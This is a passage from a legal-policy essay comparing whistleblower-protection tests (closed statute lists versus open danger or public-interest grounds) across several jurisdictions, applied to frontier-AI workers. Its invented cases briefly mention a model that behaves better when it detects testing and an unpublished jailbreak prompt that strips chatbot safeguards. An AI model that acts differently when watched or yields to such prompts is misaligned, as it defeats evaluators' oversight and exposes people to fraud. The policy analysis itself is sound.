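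The draft could also remove some existing protection. For three years it would override state laws that specifically target AI model development, but not generally applicable laws. Section 1102.5 and the New York and Illinois whistleblower statutes should survive because they apply to employers generally. SB 53's danger test applies only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that the federal act had displaced it. A Californian safety tester might then lose protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and gain protection only for reporting breaches of federal AI law, which section 1102.5 already provides for employees.

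Sayidali and colleagues still described all three as proposals in August 2026. The House draft had not been formally introduced when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared in June. Industry, civil society and labour groups soon opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Congress was still considering the defence bill in early December.

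The table compares the dangers that each law or proposal covers.

| Law or proposal | Who can report | What danger counts |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and contractors | The same |
| Illinois whistleblower statute | Employees | A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
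| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk with a listed cause |
| S.1792 | Current and former employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, if the company fails to respond appropriately |
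| Great American AI Act draft, as summarised by Obernolte's office | Employees and contractors | None without a violation of federal AI law |

### Should the law limit the causes?

Ganz and Koch argue that the law should protect reports of danger "independent of pathway", meaning regardless of how the harm might come about. They prefer New York's wording. As a fallback, they would accept SB 53's threshold of 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage, but without its list of causes.

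Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted a more definite test than SB 53 provides. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, they called for a "brightline threshold" and argued that existing law deliberately ties protection to illegal acts so that everyone knows what it covers. They added that researchers often disagree about what is risky and that a phrase such as "specific and substantial danger" is inherently subjective.

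That phrase is less new than the letter suggests, since federal courts have interpreted almost the same words for decades. The groups also claimed that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes that act as covering securities fraud, shareholder fraud and violations of securities regulators' rules, so a safety warning would normally have to involve deceiving investors to qualify. The groups' point about research is stronger, because a court can judge the danger of an under-patrolled road from its accident record, but a new AI model may have no comparable record.

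The committee gave a different reason for listing causes, saying that each listed capability would once have required expert knowledge. The working group had advised legislators to focus on risks that go beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. This reasoning could explain why SB 53 leaves out ordinary bombs, whose designs people could find long before AI. It is less convincing for the model in LawAI's example, which gives better help than a search engine would.

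SB 53 limits the dangers it covers by cause and by number of victims. The list of causes gives workers and employers some certainty in advance, because a tester can usually tell whether a model is helping with a biological weapon. The victim threshold doesn't provide that certainty, since nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of 45 deaths from a risk of 55. The list is therefore the more useful limit if legislators want definite scope, but it excludes whole categories of serious danger. Ganz and Koch's fallback would remove those exclusions and keep the victim threshold, which is harder to apply.

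A narrow definition also makes more sense for some parts of SB 53 than for others. The same idea of catastrophic risk determines what large developers must assess, manage and publish, so broadening it there would mean more work for every company, while broadening it only for whistleblowers would not require any company to run another test. Companies would still have reason to worry about confidential information, which LawAI suggests addressing by restricting who may receive the reports, for example to a secure government office. SB 53 already limits recipients, since its danger test covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Legislators could therefore drop the list of causes without giving employees any new right to disclose trade secrets to the public.

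## The public interest as a condition and as a ground

The danger tests in force in Britain and the United States don't cover a report of a lawful plan to make government departments dependent on one company's AI. Whether such a report is protected depends on how the law uses public interest. In Britain, public interest is a condition that a report must meet in addition to falling under a statutory heading, so it can only narrow protection. In France, and in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, it is a ground that can protect a report when no other ground applies.

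### Why Britain added the condition

In 2001 the Employment Appeal Tribunal opened the British statute to ordinary workplace grievances. The employer in *Parkins v Sodexho* had dismissed the claimant after he complained that having to operate a machine without supervision breached his contract. The tribunal saw no reason to exclude contractual duties from the "legal obligation" heading. After that, almost any employee who reasonably believed that the employer had broken their contract could claim to be a whistleblower. Employees had an incentive to do so, because whistleblowers can claim unfair dismissal from their first day at work and their compensation is uncapped.

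Parliament responded in 2013 by inserting the words "is made in the public interest and" into section 43B. A proposed amendment would instead have excluded breaches of the worker's own contract. The minister, Norman Lamb, opposed it because some breaches of contract have wider implications, while some minor breaches of safety law are of no interest to the public. The condition therefore applies to every heading in the section.

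The leading case on the meaning of "public interest" is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017). Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of an estate agency. He told his managers that the firm was understating profits in its internal accounts to pay less commission. He estimated the misstatement at £2 million to £3 million and said it affected the earnings of more than 100 senior managers, including him. The firm dismissed him.

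The employer argued that a disclosure about pay could be in the public interest only if it served people outside the workforce. Public Concern at Work, a charity that intervened in the case, argued that serving one person besides the whistleblower was enough. The court rejected both rules. Under the charity's rule, a complaint about holiday pay would be protected if just one other employee had the same problem. Under the employer's rule, the number of workers affected would not matter, even if a company was underpaying thousands of people.

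Lord Justice Underhill held that tribunals should consider all the circumstances, and thought that four factors suggested by Nurmohamed's lawyer might help them:

- how many people's interests the disclosure serves;
- how important those interests are, and how much the wrongdoing affects them;
- the nature of the wrongdoing, including whether it was deliberate;
- who the alleged wrongdoer is, since the conduct of a large or prominent organisation is more likely to concern the public.

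Nurmohamed won. He had alleged that a prominent business had deliberately misstated a large sum, and the number of managers affected also counted in his favour. But the court told tribunals to be cautious about relying only on the number of workers affected when the dispute is about their own contracts.

The reasonable-belief standard applies to this condition too, so a tribunal must not substitute its own view of the public interest for the worker's. The worker may also rely on better reasons they thought of afterwards, as long as they held the belief when they made the disclosure.

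Someone who warns of a dangerous AI model should rarely struggle to meet the public interest condition. The London tester who foresees a 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths would meet it easily. The condition matters more when staff complain about their own working conditions. If a company makes its safety testers work such long hours that they miss dangerous results, their complaint serves the public as well as themselves. The Court of Appeal thought the same was obviously true of overworked hospital doctors. An engineer who complains only that the company has miscalculated her bonus would probably not meet the condition.

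The four factors cannot make up for a missing heading, however strongly they favour a worker, because section 43B joins the public interest test and the seven headings with "and". The plan for government departments could affect millions of people, and the company is prominent and acting deliberately, but a report of the plan would still need to fall under one of the headings.

### *Guja* and *Halet*

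An employee in Britain or elsewhere in Europe can also invoke Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression without listing the subjects it covers. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, set out how Article 10 applies to whistleblowers.

Guja, who worked in the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters about a criminal case against four police officers. In one, the deputy speaker of parliament asked the Prosecutor General to get personally involved. Prosecutors had reopened the investigation and then dropped the case. The office dismissed Guja for leaking the letters, and the court unanimously held that the dismissal violated Article 10.

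The European Court of Human Rights returned to the subject in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC, which helped multinational companies obtain favourable tax treatment in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist fourteen tax returns of PwC clients and two covering letters. An auditor known in the judgment as A.D. had already leaked a much larger set of documents about the same practices, which were legal in Luxembourg. PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 for offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy.

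The court applied the same six criteria in both cases, without ranking them.

| Criterion | Guja | Halet |
|---|---|---|
| Were there other channels? | Moldova had no procedure for such reports, and the Prosecutor General had done nothing about the letter for six months | The practices were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so telling managers would have achieved nothing |
| Was the information in the public interest? | It concerned political pressure on prosecutors | It contributed to a debate about how multinationals pay tax |
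| Was it authentic? | Yes | Yes |
| What harm did disclosure do? | It could reduce public confidence in prosecutors | It harmed PwC and its clients, and involved theft and a breach of professional secrecy |
| Did the whistleblower act in good faith? | Yes | Yes |
| How severe was the penalty? | Dismissal, the heaviest available | A criminal conviction and fine, after dismissal |

*Guja* referred to "illegal conduct or wrongdoing". *Halet* recognises three kinds of information that can justify a disclosure: information about unlawful acts, information about lawful but reprehensible acts (such as the staff shortages at a state-owned care company in an earlier German case), and information about how public authorities function that sparks a debate about whether there is harm to the public interest. The court added that information about private companies can sometimes be of public interest too,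 for instance when it concerns their commercial practices or the accountability of their directors.

The public interest carries most weight when the act is unlawful, less when it is reprehensible, and least when the matter is only controversial. Employees should normally go to their superiors first, but the lawfulness of the employer's conduct can justify skipping that step. The court accepted that Halet could go straight to the media because PwC was doing nothing illegal that its managers could have put right.

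The Luxembourg appeal court had ruled against Halet because his documents contained no "essential, new and previously unknown information" and the harm to PwC outweighed their value. The Strasbourg judges thought this defined the public interest too narrowly, since a debate can continue for years and sometimes needs more than one warning. They also thought the appeal court had overlooked other harm, such as the damage to PwC's clients, but decided by twelve votes to five that the public interest outweighed all the harm.

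### What a Convention right adds

Article 10 can protect a whistleblower when a national statute doesn't. Luxembourg's whistleblower legislation could not apply to the PwC leaks, so the appeal court relied directly on the Convention in acquitting A.D. of handing over documents. The Convention binds governments rather than companies, but it can require a government to protect employees' freedom of expression against a private employer.

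Protection from the European Court of Human Rights is a poor substitute for a statute that clearly covers the report. The court has always declined to define a whistleblower and decides each case on its circumstances. Halet leaked the documents in 2012 and did not win until 2023. The court ordered Luxembourg to pay him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs, but it did not order PwC to take him back. Foegle (2023) argued in *New Wine in Old Bottles* that the judgment still failed to give whistleblowers a safe way to act.

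British courts must interpret statutes compatibly with the Convention as far as possible, so a tribunal might read a word such as "endangered" broadly. Protecting the employee who reports the plan for government departments would be harder, because it would amount to adding an eighth heading to a closed list. The Convention does not protect employees in San Francisco, Seoul or Tokyo.

### France: a threat to the general interest

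The EU directive sets a minimum, and France goes beyond it. A 2016 French law, Sapin 2, contained what the Assemblée nationale describes as the country's first general definition of a whistleblower. The definition covered reports of crimes, other serious breaches of law, and "grave" threats or harm to the general interest.

A 2022 amendment dropped the word "grave" from the definition. The new definition in the Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022) covers information about a crime or lesser offence, or about "a threat or harm to the general interest". The person reporting it must act in good faith and without direct payment. A report can therefore qualify on general-interest grounds without alleging an offence.

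Parliament removed "grave" from the text, but the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, still reads it as requiring some degree of seriousness. According to Lexplicite's *Statut de lanceur d'alerte* (2024), the ombudsman excludes "simple malfunctions", such as an inefficient division of work or poor communication within a company, unless they are serious enough to threaten or harm the general interest.

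*An employee cannot be penalized or dismissed for reporting a concern*, from consultation.avocat.fr, supports the principle in its title with a March 2026 decision by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes. The principle protects reports made in accordance with the 2016 law, so it doesn't settle how serious a threat must be to qualify if it breaks no law.

### Norway: censurable conditions

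Norway's *Working Environment Act* lets employees report "issues of concern", in the current translation from Arbeidstilsynet, the labour inspectorate. An older translation, hosted by the university NTNU, uses "censurable conditions". These include breaches of legislation, of the employer's written ethical guidelines, or of "ethical norms on which there is broad agreement in society". The Act's examples include danger to life or health and abuse of authority.

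Norway's Supreme Court interpreted this test in *HR-2023-2430-A* (2023). A union representative at a meat-processing plant had attended a meeting where the company, Nortura, gave his colleague a warning for allegedly calling a supervisor an idiot. The next day he emailed a senior manager to complain that the human resources officer had harassed the colleague and given him no chance to defend himself. He called the officer "arrogant, rude, disrespectful", and Nortura gave him a written warning for the email.

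The court held by four votes to one that the email was whistleblowing. Nortura's work rules required everyone to behave considerately and correctly, and the majority treated this requirement as a written ethical guideline. If the allegations were true, the officer had broken it. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether the written warning was unlawful retaliation. The dissenting judge thought the majority had made the distinction between whistleblowing and ordinary criticism less clear.

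Nortura also argued that a report must have some general interest. The court disagreed, because the Act requires public interest only when an employee goes to the media or the public. Norway's test is therefore better described as whether conduct breaks a norm, which excludes mere discontent with conduct that doesn't. Even danger to life does not qualify on its own, because it is an example of what a breach may involve. In practice, though, a company that knowingly exposes people to serious danger would probably breach a widely shared ethical norm.

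Norway's test includes company guidelines, which raises the problem Bullock and Arnold identified in California, where a company could avoid reports by promising less. But Norwegian employees can still rely on society's ethical norms, so an AI company that deleted its safety policy would still be subject to the test.

### A race and a secret

Two invented cases test how far these grounds extend. In the first, scientists at an AI company advise delaying a new model's release by three months because the model behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it, and they don't know why. A rival is about to launch, so the managers release the model the next day. The release breaks no law, and the scientists cannot identify any injury it is likely to cause. An employee gives the scientists' advice to a newspaper.

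Under the Convention, the employee could argue that the release was reprehensible, or at least a matter of legitimate public debate. Releasing models is the company's normal, lawful business, so *Halet* supports going straight to the press. Balancing the interests would be harder for the employee, because a court that saw only a matter of public debate would give the public interest less weight against the company's confidential research than if the managers had done something plainly wrong.

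In France, the company would say that this was an internal disagreement about timing, much like the malfunctions that the ombudsman excludes. The employee would need to explain what threat the model posed to people outside the company. In Norway, the employee's best evidence would be a written company policy promising to follow the scientists' advice. *Nortura* suggests that courts may treat such a document as an ethical guideline even if the company never called it one. Without such a policy, the employee would need to point to a widely shared norm, but there is no broad agreement that AI companies should not race.

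In the second case, a company's testers discover a short prompt that removes the safeguards from every leading chatbot and turns them into expert assistants for financial fraud. The company fixes its own model and tells nobody, so that its rivals will look careless when criminals find the prompt. No law requires it to warn the other companies. A danger test would probably not cover a report about this, because the likely harm is to victims' finances rather than their health.

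The open grounds are much more useful here. The testers have identified a specific harm to the public, which in France is a good argument that the general interest is threatened. In Norway, leaving people exposed to fraud to embarrass a competitor would probably breach a widely shared ethical norm. The European Court of Human Rights could reasonably find the company's silence reprehensible.

What the employee discloses, and to whom, would also matter. Publishing the prompt would help the criminals, and the European Court of Human Rights counts all the harm a disclosure does, including harm to the public. The employee would be in a stronger position if they gave the prompt to a regulator or the affected companies, or told a newspaper about the problem without including the prompt.

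In Britain, both employees could reasonably believe that disclosure was in the public interest, but section 43B would protect them only if they also reasonably believed that one of the statutory headings applied.

### Do open grounds make judges decide policy?

Critics of an open ground can object that it lets a judge in an employment case decide a political question, such as whether AI companies should slow down. Four of the dissenting judges in *Halet* made a similar complaint about certainty. They thought it was fairly easy to identify illegal conduct and much harder to say what is lawful but reprehensible. They warned that almost anything could count as a matter of debate, even a leader's health or a politician's bank balance.

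One reply is that courts already weigh the public interest when someone discloses a secret. In *Guja*, the court relied on the principle that the public interest can sometimes override a legal duty of confidence. It took this principle from *Fressoz and Roire v. France*, a case about French journalists who had published the tax assessments of the head of a major company. The dissenters in *Halet* answered that *Fressoz* protected the press and did not release the person who leaked the documents from a duty of secrecy. They also pointed to a case about a book on President Mitterrand's cancer, in which the court objected to a permanent ban on the book but made clear that doctors were still bound by medical confidentiality.

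The reply therefore shows that judges can do this kind of weighing, but not that employees should benefit from it as much as journalists do. It also works better for some disclosures than for others, and matters of debate, the category the dissenters found vaguest, may require the least political judgment. If a court treats the race as a matter of debate, it must decide whether the public had good reason to see the scientists' advice and what harm the disclosure did, but not whether the managers were right to release the model. It comes much closer to deciding policy if it calls the release reprehensible.

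Unpredictability seems the more serious problem, because no employee deciding whether to speak could have predicted how the courts would treat Halet. A trial court gave him a suspended prison sentence of nine months, and an appeal court replaced it with a fine. In 2021 a smaller panel of the Strasbourg court ruled against him, in a judgment that Verfassungsblog (2023) calls much contested. The full Grand Chamber later ruled in his favour.

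In *Chesterton*, Lord Justice Beatson defended open wording despite its uncertainty, arguing that rigid rules decide future cases before their facts are known. He thought flexibility mattered particularly in a law that protects workers' reasonable beliefs. A legislature that made the public interest a ground for protection could use the same reasonable-belief standard. The employee would then need good reasons for thinking that disclosure served the public, but would not lose protection merely because a court later weighed the interests differently.

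## Arguments for closed lists and for open tests

Supporters of closed lists start from the situation of a worker who has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled. Lord Justice Beatson's defence of open wording gives that worker little help.

### Predictability

A worker who fears dismissal may report a problem only if they are sure the law will protect them. They can check whether a statute is on a list, but they can't be sure how a judge will assess a danger or weigh the public interest. If workers do need that certainty, a list should produce more reports than an open test.

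LawAI accepts the first step and expects anything that reduces uncertainty to bring more people forward. Some British evidence supports the second step. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), commissioned by the UK government, draws on 35 interviews, six focus groups and 67 publications. Regulators' staff told the researchers that "public interest" was hard to understand and explain. Some of the publications argued that people hold back if they cannot predict whether the law will protect them.

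The study also gives a reason to doubt the first step. Many of the whistleblowers in it learned what the law protected only after speaking up, and vague wording cannot deter people who haven't read it. But these whistleblowers had all made a report, so their experience is not evidence about people who read the law and kept quiet.

A list is also harder to use than its supporters assume. A worker can quickly find a title among Japan's 509 listed statutes, but must then work out whether the company has breached that statute and whether the breach carries a penalty. Supporters can reply that a lawyer could answer those questions but could only guess how an open test would apply. That helps workers who take advice first, but others raise a concern informally with a colleague or manager and learn later that they may have made a legal disclosure.

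Legislators can add a danger test to a list without making protection any less certain for a worker who reports a breach of a listed law. Replacing the list with an any-breach test also preserves that certainty, since every breach of a listed law is a breach of some law. Employers do lose certainty, because a report on an unlisted subject might now qualify.

Supporters of lists can still fairly reply that an open ground can mislead. Someone who would have kept quiet under a list may speak up under a danger test, lose in court, and end up without a job. Grant Thornton describes a similar "expectation gap" in Britain, where employers and regulators invite a broader range of concerns than the statute protects. But that gap comes as much from the statute's narrowness as from its vagueness, and a broader statute would shrink it.

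### Criminal penalties

Certainty matters more when retaliation is a crime, as it now is in Japan, because a criminal law should let people know in advance what it forbids. If the offence is punishing a worker for a protected disclosure, people need to know which disclosures are protected. "Danger" and "public interest" have no precise limits, so on this argument only a list can support a criminal penalty. Korea's commission defends its strict definition partly in this way.

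Ireland looks like a counterexample. Its Protected Disclosures Act 2014 lists several "relevant wrongdoings", one of which has the same wording as the British danger heading. A 2022 amendment, in force since January 2023, made it a crime to penalise a worker for a protected disclosure, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison and a fine of €250,000. An Irish manager can therefore commit a crime by dismissing an engineer for reasonably warning of a danger, even if the danger involves no breach of the law.

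This shows that a legislature can combine the two, but prosecutors may not be able to make much use of the combination. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the warning qualified, and the defence could argue that a 2 per cent chance of disaster doesn't make anyone "likely to be endangered". Courts tend to resolve real doubts about the reach of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Because the same words govern civil claims, a narrow reading in a criminal trial could also hurt workers who only want compensation.

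On the other hand, employers can easily avoid this crime. A manager who can't tell whether a warning qualifies can choose not to punish anyone for it, and can still dismiss the engineer for fraud or poor work. A vague offence is more troubling when it leaves people unsure how to carry on an ordinary activity, but most employers don't need to punish staff for warnings.

Legislators who remain worried can limit the criminal penalty and leave the protection broad. Under a provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, retaliating against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence can lead to ten years in prison. The provision does not cover retaliation against someone who only warned of a danger, so American workers must challenge that by other means. Japan could similarly keep prison sentences for retaliation over reports about listed laws and give workers who make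 other reports only a civil claim.

### Weak reports

Another worry about open tests is that almost anyone can call a problem dangerous. If the authorities receive many weak reports, they may check fewer reports, and companies that behave badly may escape notice. Bigus and Momsen (2023), who reviewed the economic research, conclude that protecting whistleblowers reduces the harm they suffer but may also encourage claims without merit.

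*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Hamburg with 600 people, nearly all students. They played 30 rounds in changing groups of four, each with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a fictitious law, gaining 50 points and harming the bystander. The employee could then ask the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor couldn't see what the employer had done and had to pay for any investigation. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee unless the employee had earned protection.

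About half the employees had low productivity, so the employer would profit from replacing them. These employees had a reason to make a false report if it would save their jobs. In one version of the game, nobody could earn protection. A second version represented laws based on reasonable belief, and any report earned protection. In a third, a report earned protection only if an investigation confirmed it.

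| Result | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-productivity employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| High-productivity employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Low-productivity employees who made a false report | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| High-productivity employees who made a false report | 14% | 38% | 5% |
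| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Employers who misbehaved, with a low-productivity employee | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Employers who misbehaved, with a high-productivity employee | 42% | 56% | 46% |

Protecting every report brought in more true reports and many more false ones. Misbehaviour did not fall. It rose from 42 to 56 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant. The prosecutors' incentives help explain why protection did not reduce misbehaviour. Compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one, so investigating raised a prosecutor's expected score only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports fell from 71 per cent without protection to 58 per cent when every report was protected.

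These results provide little direct evidence about scope, because every version of the game had the same single law. Mechtenberg and colleagues varied how employees qualified for protection, not what they could report. An employee trying to save their job can invent a breach of a food safety act as easily as a danger, and countries with closed lists also protect people who are honestly mistaken. The same paper cites Thüsing and Forst's comparison of 23 countries, which found that workers often keep their protection even when nobody turns out to have misbehaved.

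The experiment also made lying unusually safe because it treated every report as reasonable. Real workers usually need some evidence, and Korea, for example, denies protection to people who know their report is false.

Supporters of lists could still argue that a danger is harder to check than a breach. An inspector can often establish whether a company filed a required report, but no inspection can establish whether a model carried a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In the main versions of the game, an investigation always revealed the truth. In a further version, which protected only confirmed reports, investigators missed 30 per cent of real misbehaviour. Employers with low-productivity employees then misbehaved 32 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. With high-productivity employees, the figure rose from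 46 to 65 per cent. Requiring confirmation therefore seems a poor way to screen reports about uncertain dangers.

The same arithmetic makes weak reports less of a problem when the stakes are high. If the prosecutor had gained 1,980 points instead of 10 for investigating a guilty employer, investigating would have been worthwhile even if only one report in a hundred was true. An authority that receives warnings about possible mass deaths should be willing to check many that turn out to be wrong, if it has enough staff. The original objection is much stronger for minor dangers, such as a loose stair carpet.

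Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. Some of Grant Thornton's sources said workers use the British law tactically to raise concerns that aren't genuine, but the study could not establish how often this happens.

### Secrets

An accurate report that contains trade secrets may harm a company more than a weak report would. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a developer could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

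A list test does little to prevent this, because it restricts a report's subject, not its contents. Suppose an engineer discovers that a company trained its model on stolen medical records. Data protection law is on Japan's list and in the EU's annex, so the subject qualifies. The engineer could still send a newspaper the complete training code along with evidence of the breach. By contrast, a tester who tells a secure government office about a lawful but dangerous model reveals nothing to the company's competitors.

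Limiting who can receive a report therefore addresses the problem more directly than limiting what the report can be about. US law already provides models for this. LawAI notes that the federal statutes protecting railroad and trucking workers direct agencies to set up a process for reporting security problems. For AI, LawAI would prefer an agency that has experience handling sensitive information about AI security.

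But if only one office may receive reports, workers depend on that office to be competent and independent. They would have no one else to report to if officials ignored a warning, or if the danger came from the government's own use of a model. The EU directive addresses the first problem by generally letting workers go public once an authority has failed to act in time. This makes a later leak more likely, but it gives the authority a reason to respond.

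In the United States, the subject of a report also affects whether an employee may reveal a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects an employee from liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover a New York tester who reports a danger but suspects no violation. New York law could stop the company from dismissing the tester for the report, but the company might still sue over the trade secrets in it. Only Congress can widen the federal immunity, so a state law that covers reports of danger may protect employees less than it appears to.

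### Having someone who can act

Even a confidential report achieves little if nobody can act on it. The Korean and Japanese definitions largely prevent this problem because they cover only breaches that some official or court can punish or correct. But a danger that breaks no law may fall outside every authority's powers. Supporters of lists can argue that encouraging workers to report such dangers puts those workers at risk for nothing.

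British evidence partly supports this. A whistleblower and an employer told Grant Thornton that the technology sector has no regulator of its own for staff to report to. One regulator in the study said that up to 90 per cent of the disclosures it receives fall outside its remit. It usually tells the worker to try another organisation, which causes delay. A worker who reports to the wrong body may also lose protection.

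However, the most useful recipient of a safety warning is often the employer, who needs no legal power to act. If the London tester's head of research takes the warning seriously, the company can cancel Monday's release. Some authorities can also act without a breach. For example, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model to study systemic risks. A breach also does not guarantee that an authority can act. The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them.

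The argument is stronger when the employer refuses to listen and the only outside recipient enforces existing law. California's attorney general can receive a covered employee's warning under SB 53, but has no obvious power to stop a release that breaks no law. The attorney general could still alert other agencies or the legislature. LawAI describes AI whistleblower laws as a cheap way for the government to gather information, and on that view a report can be worthwhile even if it leads to no penalty. The lack of a suitable authority is a better reason to create one than to deny protection to people who report dangers.

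### New risks and slow legislation

The main argument for open tests is that closed lists tend to exclude reports about new kinds of danger. A list contains only existing laws, and legislatures often act only after harm has occurred. Yet early reports can be the most valuable, because outsiders don't yet know about the danger and the company can still change its plans.

The Nth Room case in Korea shows how long it can take to add a law to the list, even when the conduct is already a crime. For a new technology, whistleblower protection may be delayed twice, first until the legislature regulates the technology and then until someone adds the new law to the list.

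A closed list can also keep legislators from learning what it omits. They need information from insiders to know what to regulate, but the list doesn't protect insiders who report problems that aren't yet regulated. Some will speak up anyway, as the signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter did, but fewer will do so if it puts their careers at risk.

Legislators do not always wait for harm, though. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to manage the risk of catastrophes that have not happened. A list can also grow quickly where the cabinet can extend it, as in Japan. These examples weaken the argument, but legislators who act early still tend to regulate disasters that people have already imagined, as SB 53 does with its list of causes. And a cabinet can add only existing laws to a list.

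A stronger reply is that a list test can cover unforeseen risks if the listed laws impose open-ended duties, as the example of the hospital model showed. But this moves the uncertainty from the whistleblower law to the AI law. If "danger" is too vague for an employment tribunal, "systemic risk" is hardly more precise. A legislature that objects to vague standards has more reason to avoid them in the AI law than in the whistleblower law, because a company that misjudges "systemic risk" can face a fine of millions of euros as well as a claim from one worker.

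Early warnings are also more likely to be wrong, because people know less about a new technology. That is a good reason not to ban a product based on one report, but a weaker reason to let the company fire the person who made the report, since protecting that person doesn't require anyone to agree with them.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have long debated a more general version of this choice. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Legislators decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, while courts decide the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, afterwards. Rules generally cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply.

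A rule is therefore worth writing if people will use it often enough. Suppose a rule costs £1 million more to draft than a standard covering the same subject, but saves £2,000 in legal advice and court time each time someone relies on it. The rule pays for itself after 500 uses. Reports about food labelling or unpaid wages could easily reach that number. But a flaw that makes hospital AI models exhaust the supply of an antibiotic may occur only once, and no legislature could afford to write a separate rule for every such possibility.

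These figures leave out the harm caused by mistakes. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that every rule is a generalisation that will sometimes fail to serve its purpose. A restaurant that bans dogs to keep the room quiet will turn away a silent dog and admit a shouting customer. Japan's list similarly includes the law on golf club memberships but not the AI Promotion Act. Schauer thought it can still be rational to accept such results in exchange for predictability and limits on officials' discretion.

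The choice between a closed list and an open test depends on which mistakes do more harm. When the law protects a trivial report, the employer has to tolerate an annoying employee or pay compensation. When it fails to protect an important one, the worker may stay silent and other people may be hurt. For most workplace complaints these harms are perhaps similar, and the savings from a clear rule could justify a closed list. For frontier AI the second mistake could be far more harmful, which favours an open test.

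Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how complex a law should be. A list of 509 statutes is settled in advance, but it is so complex that few workers can use it without help. An any-breach test is simpler for workers, and most of its content is also settled in advance. On Kaplow's approach, a long list loses part of the usual advantage of a rule, that people can easily find out what it means before they act.

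The difference also tends to shrink over time. Schauer argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that people who apply rules soften them with exceptions, while people who apply standards gradually make them more like rules. In whistleblower law, Korea added "equivalent" public interests to its harm requirement, and American courts now use the *Chambers* factors to give "substantial and specific danger" a more settled meaning. An open test will therefore probably be least predictable when it is new, or when courts first apply it to a new technology.

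### What case numbers can show

Ideally, figures from real cases would show which test protects more people. Grant Thornton analysed British employment tribunal statistics from April 2014 to March 2021 and classified 38 per cent of closed whistleblowing claims as ending in the employee's favour, compared with 42 per cent of closed claims of all kinds. Closed claims include settlements and withdrawals as well as judgments. Other publications it reviewed give success rates of between 3 and 21 per cent after a full hearing.

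None of these figures separates reports of danger from reports of illegality. The researchers tried using an AI model to extract the grounds and outcomes of claims from 6,784 tribunal documents, but abandoned the attempt after checking its answers against 25 cases they had read themselves and finding too many errors. A current model would probably do much better, so someone could now fill this gap fairly cheaply.

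British regulators' records are even less helpful. The regulators reported 193,260 disclosures over the five years to March 2022, and the yearly total rose from 38,351 in 2019/20 to 48,972 in 2021/22. But some regulators counted only reports that might qualify for protection, while others counted every concern. After the Pensions Regulator changed its policy, the number of disclosures it reported fell by 99.9 per cent in one year. Differences in counting would be a bigger problem in a comparison between countries.

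A lower win rate under an open test is not evidence that the test has failed, because adding such a test can lower the rate while protecting more people. Suppose 100 workers sue under a list test and 50 win. The legislature then adds a danger test, which brings in another 100 claims, of which 30 succeed. The win rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent, although the law now protects 30 more people and no one has lost protection.

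Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. Bigus and Momsen found that European and American rules differ considerably in the protection they offer and in whether they pay rewards. British workers told Grant Thornton about legal costs, delays, and employers with far more resources, which could all affect the outcome of a case on any subject. If workers in Korea won more often than workers in Britain, the reason could be the list of laws, the remedies, the courts, or the kind of person who decides to sue.

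Studies within one country would be more informative. OSHA investigates retaliation under many American statutes, some of which protect reports of hazards while others protect only reports of violations. It dismissed 56 per cent of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to Mechtenberg and colleagues. Researchers could separate those cases by type of statute to compare different tests within one agency, although the workers covered, such as railroad workers and accountants, would still differ in other ways.

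Korea added 182 laws to its list on a single date in November 2020. Researchers could also compare reports about the newly listed subjects with reports about subjects already on the list, before and after that change. A flat number of reports would still be ambiguous. As Mechtenberg and colleagues point out, protection might have encouraged no one to speak, or it might have encouraged so many people that employers began to behave better. The comparison also could not show what a danger test would add, because every newly protected report would still have to concern a breach of a listed law.

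## Five reports about frontier AI under each test

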